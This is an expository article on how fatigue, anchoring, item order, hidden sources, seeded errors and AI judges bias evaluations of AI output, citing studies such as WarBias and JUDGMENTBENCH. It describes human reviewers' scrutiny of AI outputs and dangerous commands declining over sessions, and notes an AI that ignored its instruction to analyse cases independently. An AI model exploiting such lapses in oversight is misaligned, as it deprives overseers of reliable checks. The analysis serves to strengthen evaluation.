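Four of the seven readers said afterwards that they hadn't felt tired. Of the other three, one thought that fatigue would have changed their answers and two said "maybe". The readers had a week to finish, so they could rest between sittings. A steady pace suggests that readers weren't rushing, but it doesn't show that their judgments were accurate. Pairs of readers agreed on 53.8% of their choices, compared with 50% expected by chance, and there were no right answers to check against, so the readers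 could have become less careful without anyone noticing.

### The reviewers who stopped rejecting

The most striking decline comes from lay people judging AI output. Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026), in *WarBias*, built a test of whether language models favour stereotypes about war veterans and people displaced within their own country. A Ukrainian language model wrote the sentences in sets of three, consisting of a stereotype, a sentence that counters it and an unrelated sentence about the same group. In the second round of checking, 34 volunteers reviewed the sets on cards in an app, swiping right to accept and left to reject:

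| Position in the session | Reviews | Rejected | Median time per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 243 | 31.3% | 44.0 seconds |
| 6–10 | 155 | 24.5% | 28.2 seconds |
| 11–20 | 202 | 28.7% | 28.3 seconds |
| 21–50 | 188 | 9.6% | 19.9 seconds |
| 51 or later | 145 | 6.9% | 17.4 seconds |

Reviewers rejected 28.7% of the first 20 cards and 8.4% of the rest. This looks like decision fatigue, because accepting took a single swipe while rejecting meant choosing a reason. The review times fit this explanation less well. They fell most after the first five cards, when the rejection rate changed little, so reviewers may just have been learning to use the app.

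About one card in ten contained a planted error, such as a typo or a sentence from a different set. Across 109 reviews, 20 reviewers flagged 79.8% of these errors, so they were paying attention for much of the time. But Makovska and colleagues give one rate for all positions in a session, so detection could have stayed near 80% throughout or fallen from 90% early on to 60% later.

A falling rejection rate can have at least three causes besides fatigue, and each takes a different analysis to rule out. Reviewers who stay for long sessions may be more lenient than those who leave early, the items may get better, or reviewers may learn with practice to stop rejecting good work.

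### Comparing reviewers with themselves

Suppose ten people review AI outputs. Six strict reviewers stop after 20 outputs, and four lenient ones continue to 60:

| Reviewers | Rejected among the first 20 | Rejected among the next 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Six who stop at 20 | 42 of 120 (35%) | None reviewed |
| Four who continue | 12 of 80 (15%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| Everyone together | 54 of 200 (27%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |

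The rejection rate across all reviewers falls by 17 percentage points. But each of the four who continued rejected 3 of the first 20 outputs and 4 of the next 40, a fall of only 5 points. The other 12 points appear because the strict reviewers left. Comparing each reviewer's late verdicts with their own early ones removes this error.

Makovska and colleagues found something similar in their project. The six reviewers with 40 or more reviews rejected fewer cards overall than the others. But each of the six also rejected fewer cards after the twentieth than before it. If their standards and the cards had stayed the same, each reviewer would have been equally likely to reject more or fewer, and all six would have rejected fewer only once in 64 times. Differences between the reviewers who stayed for long sessions and those who didn't therefore explain part of the decline, but probably not all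 of it. We can't tell how much they explain without knowing how far each reviewer's own rejections fell.

### Comparing the same items early and late

The app gave priority to sets that earlier reviewers had disagreed about, then to sets that were partly reviewed or that someone had flagged in the first round, and last to sets that nobody had reviewed. The worst cards therefore tended to come early, so even a reviewer who never tired and kept the same standards would have rejected fewer cards as the session went on. This applies to all six long-session reviewers.

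The remedy is to compare verdicts on the same item when it comes early for one reviewer and late for another. A regression can do this while also allowing for differences between reviewers:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a_reviewer + b_item + δ × position

Here P is the probability of a rejection, a_reviewer measures how strict the reviewer is, and b_item measures how objectionable the item is. A negative δ means that the same reviewer is less likely to reject work of the same quality later in a session.

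The regression needs items that several people reviewed. In the second round of WarBias, only 177 of the 736 sets had two or more reviews, so the estimate would be imprecise. Another option is to compare early and late cards from the same priority level. The app ordered the cards within each level by a scrambled code, which is close to random, so this comparison would remove much of the confounding between fatigue and item quality. In the first round, 16 students worked through a spreadsheet in the same order, so no analysis of those reviews could separate the effect of fatigue from differences in quality between early and late items.

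### Separating practice from fatigue

A reviewer who doesn't yet understand the rules may reject good sentences. The WarBias app explained each planted error as soon as a reviewer missed it, so reviewers could learn what counted as a fault. If they did, a lower rejection rate late in the session would mean better judgment. The regression above can't distinguish this from fatigue, because practice and fatigue both increase with position.

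Planted errors and sets that experts have confirmed are sound can help separate the effects of practice and fatigue, if both appear throughout the session. Practice should reduce needless rejections while reviewers catch at least as many errors, whereas fatigue should make them miss more. A break also helps separate the two, because people keep what they have learned overnight but recover from tiredness. If a reviewer's rejection rate falls during a session and jumps back up the next morning on cards of the same quality, practice can't have caused the fall.

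This test needs many more planted errors than most projects include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70%, researchers would need about 290 reviews of planted errors from early in the sessions and 290 from late. WarBias had 109 in total.

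## What these biases do to a measured result, and which designs limit them

A developer who doubts one expert's score usually asks more experts and takes the average. This reduces the noise but leaves any bias that the experts share. If every rater's score is off by the same amount b, and the scores also scatter with a standard deviation of σ, the typical error in the average of n raters is

√(b² + σ²/n)

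Suppose b is 0.4 points on a five-point scale, perhaps because every rater saw the same generous draft score, and σ is 1.0. Adding raters helps at first, but the error never falls below 0.4:

| Raters | Typical error, b = 0.4 | Typical error, b = 0.2 | Chance that a 95% interval contains the true score, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 89% |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 2% |

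Researchers calculate a confidence interval from how much raters' scores vary, so the interval doesn't account for a bias that all the raters share. With 100 raters, the interval is so narrow that it almost always misses the true score. For a panel of 25, halving the bias reduces the error more than adding any number of raters.

### Biases that cancel and biases that change the ranking

Many evaluations only have to show which of two systems is better. If q is a system's true quality and b is the bias in its score, the measured lead of system A over system B is

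(q_A − q_B) + (b_A − b_B)

A bias that affects both systems' scores equally cancels out of the difference between them. An expert who takes a point off every output does not distort the comparison, as long as that expert judges both systems.

Anchoring doesn't fully cancel out when two systems are compared, because the same anchor moves different scores by different amounts. Suppose experts give a displayed score a weight of 0.3 and their own judgment a weight of 0.7. If a 7 appears beside every output, a true lead of 0.5 points shrinks to 0.35, but the better system still scores higher. If the screen instead shows each system's own earlier score, 8 for A and 6 for B, the anchors give A an extra 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. Even if B is now better by 0.5 points, its lead shrinks to 0.35 before the anchors' difference is added, so A scores 0.25 points higher.

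Missed errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose system A makes errors in 10% of its outputs and system B in 6%. If reviewers catch 40% of each system's errors, the measured rates are 4% for A and 2.4% for B, which are too low but in the right order. If A writes so fluently that reviewers catch only 30% of its errors, compared with 60% of B's, the measured rates are 3% for A and 3.6% for B, and A wrongly appears more accurate.

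| Source of bias | Ranking usually survives if | Ranking can change if |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Experts see the same score beside both systems, or none | Each system's output appears with its own score |
| Carry-over | Outputs come in random order | One system's outputs always follow the other's |
| Availability | Experts don't know which system they are judging | Experts remember a striking failure by one of them |
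| Loss aversion | Neither version carries a label | One version is labelled as current |
| Ownership and dislike of AI | The source is hidden | Experts prompted one system, or know which text is human |
| Fatigue and falling scrutiny | Both systems appear throughout the session | One system always comes last |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Experts who record their own score before seeing anyone else's can't anchor on the other score. The clearest test of this remedy involved trainees who were making decisions with AI advice, not grading AI output. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 Chinese students in teacher training to three groups. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the students chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI's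 recommendation and could then revise the answer, another saw the recommendation first, and the third got no AI advice. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading.

| Recommendation | Plan and reason both correct, own judgment first | Plan and reason both correct, recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Students who saw misleading advice before answering copied it completely 46.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for those who answered first. With misleading advice, students who answered first did about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse.

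By these averages, judging first gives better results unless the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. That threshold is uncertain because the one-point difference under correct advice could be due to chance. The confidence interval for that difference also includes a loss of roughly 12 points, which would lower the threshold to about 57%.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no overall advantage to showing physicians the AI's opinion before or after they gave their own answers. In the trial, 70 American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The 27 who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and the 43 who answered first and then revised scored 82%. The adjusted difference was 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the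 AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

These results don't contradict Yan's. The AI alone scored 87% and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so physicians who anchored on that advice usually benefited. The trial therefore provides little evidence about protection from bad advice.

Having the 43 physicians answer first did make it possible to count the cases that the AI made worse. They scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion. Afterwards, their marks for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

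The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. It was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. But in a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. If an evaluation needs two independent opinions, the AI must not see the expert's answer either.

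Answering before seeing a suggestion doesn't protect an expert's verdict if the expert can still change it. In the eardrum experiment, participants abandoned 54% of their correct diagnoses after seeing a wrong suggestion. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who had answered first were less accurate than the others once the AI began to fail.

An evaluation can avoid this problem more easily than a clinic can. A patient needs the best final decision, which may come from combining both opinions, but someone measuring an AI's quality can rely on the expert's first score alone. If the expert later sees the AI's score and finds a real mistake, the organisation can record the correction separately.

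The main drawback is time. Everett and colleagues' physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they didn't, though this difference could be due to chance. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) compared AI help from the start with AI help as a later check. Eight professionals marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. Using the AI as a later check improved their counts of these events but took longer, and most of them preferred help from the start. The researchers judged accuracy by the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so the measure favours anyone who follows the AI's suggestions.

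### Random order and hidden sources

Randomising the order turns the bias from carry-over into noise, although carry-over still occurs. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. In random order, carry-over adds scatter of about 2 points to each score, or about 0.2 points to an average of 100 scores. If two systems' outputs alternate and one system is 10 points better, the same carry-over reduces its lead to about 8 points, however many outputs the experts judge.

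A balanced design goes further by showing each system equally often early and late, and equally often on the left and right of the screen in paired comparisons. Balance matters most when each expert judges few outputs, because a random order can easily put most of one system's outputs at the end. Software does nearly all of the extra work, although experts may have to switch between subjects more often. The effects of a fixed order can't be corrected for afterwards. Yan showed every student the scenarios in the same order, so nobody can tell whether a late scenario was hard or the students were tired.

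Hiding the source is just as easy, and it addresses some of the largest effects in this literature. In the relabelling experiments with crowdworkers, labels changed the share who chose the human text by 32 to 37 percentage points. Everett and colleagues hid from their graders whether a physician or the AI had written an answer.

An output's style can reveal its source even when the source is hidden from the experts, so researchers should ask them afterwards to guess which system wrote each output. If the guesses are no better than chance, the source stayed hidden. Hiding the source can't remove a bias towards something visible in the text, such as length.

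### More time and shorter sessions

Checking a suggestion takes time, so people in a hurry may accept it more often. In an early test of this, *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) asked 47 lay crowdworkers to predict whether students would pass a course, with an AI's prediction on the screen. On 8 of the 36 questions, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

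In a second experiment, with 479 people, varying the time by the AI's confidence did not improve overall accuracy. Participants who got 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who always had about 18 seconds and 61.9% for those who worked without the AI. Participants whose time varied and who were also told how confident the AI was were right 61.9% of the time.

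When the AI was both unsure and wrong, people given 25 seconds and no AI answered 61.8% of questions correctly. With the same 25 seconds and the AI's answer in view, they answered 37.5% correctly, or 43.8% if they also knew that the AI was unsure. Extra time recovered only a little of the lost accuracy.

These results seem to conflict with the four studies by Röseler and colleagues, in which time pressure had no effect on anchoring. The tasks may explain the difference. Crowdworkers with more time could read more of a student's record and find reasons to reject the prediction, whereas someone estimating an unfamiliar quantity has little to look up. Extra time should therefore help experts when they have evidence to check.

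In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an AI's estimates a weight of about 0.51 in their final answers, and the weight appeared to rise under time pressure. Neither result shows a bias by itself. A weight near one half would be correct if the AI and the experts were equally accurate and made independent errors. Giving the AI more weight under time pressure could also be sensible, since hurried experts make larger errors.

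The evidence for shorter sessions is indirect. Reviewers in the WarBias project rejected far fewer cards after the first 20, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but neither result separates fatigue from other causes. Shorter sessions also can't fix errors that reviewers make from the start. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, so stopping everyone before the fiftieth request would have kept the rate near 17% at best.

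Breaks also add time, because experts need to get back into the task. If they spend ten minutes rereading the instructions after each break, splitting a two-hour session into four adds half an hour, or 25%. An organisation can find out whether shorter sessions are worthwhile by assigning session lengths at random and comparing how many known errors the experts catch.

### Prompts to check

The simplest remedy is to tell people to be careful, but it seems to be one of the weakest. In Yan's experiment, the students who saw the recommendation first also got a message asking them to reread the scenario and reconsider. They still copied nearly half of the misleading recommendations. Every student in that group got the message, so we can't tell whether it helped a little, but it didn't solve the problem. Training doesn't guarantee protection either, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues'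 first trial had completed 20 hours of it.

Making people look harder has also had limited success in studies of rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency in visual search to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. Using an eye tracker to show them which areas they had missed did not make their searches more thorough. Filming them improved detection overall, but the effect remained.

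Some stronger interventions require evaluators to act. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which users deferred to an AI's wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to deliberate. But the required action has to be chosen carefully, because crowdworkers who had to correct each error they reported objected to fewer of the AI's figures.

A prompt can reduce agreement with wrong advice by making people suspicious of all advice. Suppose a prompt makes experts reject an extra 10% of an AI's right answers and an extra 10% of its wrong ones, and that they replace each rejected right answer with a wrong one and each rejected wrong answer with a right one. Accuracy would stay the same in an experiment where half of the answers are wrong, but it would fall by eight percentage points in ordinary use with 10% wrong. The June 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians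 concerns behavioural nudges, a remedy of this kind. Such nudges need to improve decisions about bad advice without worsening decisions about good advice.

### Seeded errors and probe trials

None of these designs guarantees that reviewers find every error, so an organisation also needs to know how many they miss. Seeded errors provide an estimate. Suppose reviewers find 4 real errors in 500 AI outputs, and catch 12 of 30 seeded errors that the organisation has mixed in. They catch 40% of the seeded errors, so the estimated number of real errors is

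4 / (12/30) = 10

The estimated error rate is 2%, compared with the 0.8% that the reviewers found. This estimate assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If real errors are twice as hard to spot, reviewers catch only 20% of them, and there are about 20 real errors in total. People who plant errors tend to choose ones they can describe easily, such as a wrong date, so the correction will often be too small. Drawing the seeded errors from real mistakes that earlier reviewers missed would make the test harder and more realistic.

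Thirty seeded errors also give only a rough estimate. With 12 of the 30 detected, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 25% to 58%, which puts the estimated total of real errors between 7 and 16. The true range is wider, because finding four real errors also depended partly on chance.

Seeding can also change the detection rate it is meant to measure, because it makes errors more common. If 10 of 500 outputs contain real errors, adding 30 outputs with seeded errors raises the faulty share from 2% to 7.5% (40 of 530). Since people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, reviewers may catch more real errors than they would have without the seeding.

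Becker and colleagues tested whether this side effect could be used as a remedy. Their participants were students searching for letters on a screen, so the results apply only indirectly to experts reading AI output. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among 11 or 12 similar shapes, and only 10% of the real trials contained one. Adding probe trials, which contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, raised the share of Ts they found in the real trials. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

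In the second experiment, students had to look for either a T or an O. When every probe contained the same letter, they found that letter more often in the real trials but got no better at finding the other one. When 20% of the probes contained a letter, students got slightly better at finding it, and more frequent probes with that letter helped more.

In the third experiment, the students found 75.6% of the targets with probes, up from 68.0% without them. Eye tracking showed that with probes they looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the probes, which may explain the improvement. They didn't inspect more items before giving up. In the fourth experiment, probes helped even without feedback, which suggests that they work mainly by making targets seem more common. Feedback still appeared useful for the letter that was rarer in the probes.

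If reviewers of AI output respond in the same way, an organisation that plants only invented citations in the output will get reviewers who are good at finding those, but not necessarily other errors. It should vary the errors and report detection separately for each type. Airports use a similar system, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners when they have found one.

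Using probes as a remedy takes many of them. Becker and colleagues added 50 probes to 250 real trials, which raised the share of targets from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% with 500 outputs that contain 10 real errors, an organisation would have to add about 150 faulty outputs. Measuring how much reviewers miss takes fewer seeded errors than changing how they search. In either case, someone has to remove every seeded error before the work goes into use.

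### Rubrics and pairwise choice

The form of the question also affects which biases enter the result. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise choice with rubrics, which list criteria in advance and give points for each. In the study, 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience judged AI output on 30 legal tasks.

The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce excellent, good and intermediate versions of each piece of work so that the order of quality was known. Each lawyer judged a task's three versions either with a rubric written by legal experts or by comparing them in pairs. The tasks came in random order and alternated between the two methods.

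| Measure | Rubric | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Version intended to be better came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlations make the gap look larger than it is for a single judgment. Yang and colleagues calculated them after combining all the lawyers' judgments on a task, and with only three versions to rank, a modest but consistent preference can produce a perfect correlation. By win rate, a single choice agreed with the intended order about two-thirds of the time, while a comparison of two rubric scores agreed with it only slightly more often than chance.

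Much of the advantage of pairwise choice may come from length. Better versions tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker version in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, then asked lawyers to judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the original preference above chance was associated with length. If that share applies to all the pairs, removing it would leave a win rate of about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. This doesn't prove a length bias, since a legal analysis that covers more exceptions is both longer and better. The lawyers may also have used length as a shortcut, which would help explain why they were so fast.

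The intended order isn't fully reliable either, because a model told to write an excellent analysis may not produce one. Another model, GPT-5.4, chose the "excellent" version over the "good" one in only 69 of 100 comparisons. The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to these differences, since about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. The study therefore shows that these rubrics worked badly here, not that rubrics in general do.

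Pairwise choice clearly helps when experts differ in strictness, because lawyers who never give high marks can still say which of two memos they prefer. Pairwise choice also removes the numerical scale on which a displayed score could act as an anchor. But the order in which experts read the outputs can sway them, and a preference doesn't show whether either output is good enough to use. Pairwise choice seems better for ranking outputs, provided each output appears first equally often. Experts making a safety decision need defined criteria, because the better of two answers may still contain a dangerous dose.

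### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges don't get tired and have no drafts of their own to defend, but, like human experts, they are influenced by earlier scores. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they also told the judge that the text was a revision and had received a particular earlier score, which they chose at random from scores below the 4.0 needed for acceptance.

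Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed. In a separate test on company data with human labels, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of the corrections that judges would otherwise have made and turned 10% of their correct judgments into wrong ones. Asking a judge to reason step by step or to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the overall effect on scores.

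The models had no information showing that the earlier scores were random, so some movement towards them may have been reasonable. The effect also differed somewhat from anchoring in people. In the cases that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely, mentioning an earlier failing score had a marked effect, but how high or low the score was within the failing range mattered little. The models may have responded mainly to the information that the text had failed before. In either case, a model that is shown an earlier score doesn't provide an independent second opinion.

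Earlier verdicts similarly influence later ones when one conversation covers many items. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions. When 90% of the earlier answers were the same, the models' answers moved towards that answer by about five percentage points on average. The shift was about twice as large when a model was unsure about an item. Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires instead moved away from their previous decision, so a panel of people and AI judges could contain both errors.

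Five earlier answers had as much effect as 50, and runs of "no" had more effect than runs of "yes". Even an equal mixture moved the models slightly towards "no", so interleaving good and bad items only partly removes the bias. The size of the effect is uncertain because Temkit couldn't classify 7% of the responses. Under the least favourable assumption about them, the effect nearly disappears (d falls from 0.17 to about 0.03).

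A developer can erase an AI judge's memory between items, which is impossible with a human expert. Starting a new conversation for each item, without earlier scores, removes the influence of both the earlier items and their scores. This takes more computation because the judge has to process the instructions again each time. As with human experts, the developer should also hide the source of each output and balance the order of paired outputs.

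A new conversation doesn't remove a preference the model learned in training. Running the same judge 100 times reduces the random error, σ/√n, but leaves the bias, b, unchanged, and different models may share a bias toward long or confident answers. AI judges also don't always reproduce expert judgment. In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4, like the lawyers, recovered the intended order better from pairs than from rubrics. But its rankings had an average correlation with the lawyers' of only 0.375 when both used pairs and 0.200 when both used rubrics.

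A developer can combine the two. For example, an AI judge scores 5,000 outputs, and experts score a random 200 of them without seeing its scores. The developer estimates the AI's bias relative to the experts by subtracting their average score on those 200 from the AI's, then subtracts this estimate from the AI's average over all 5,000. If the differences on individual outputs have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the standard error of the correction is about 0.07 points. The developer should repeat the correction for each system being compared, because the AI's bias may differ between them. The correction aligns the AI's average with the experts', so any bias the experts share remains in the result.
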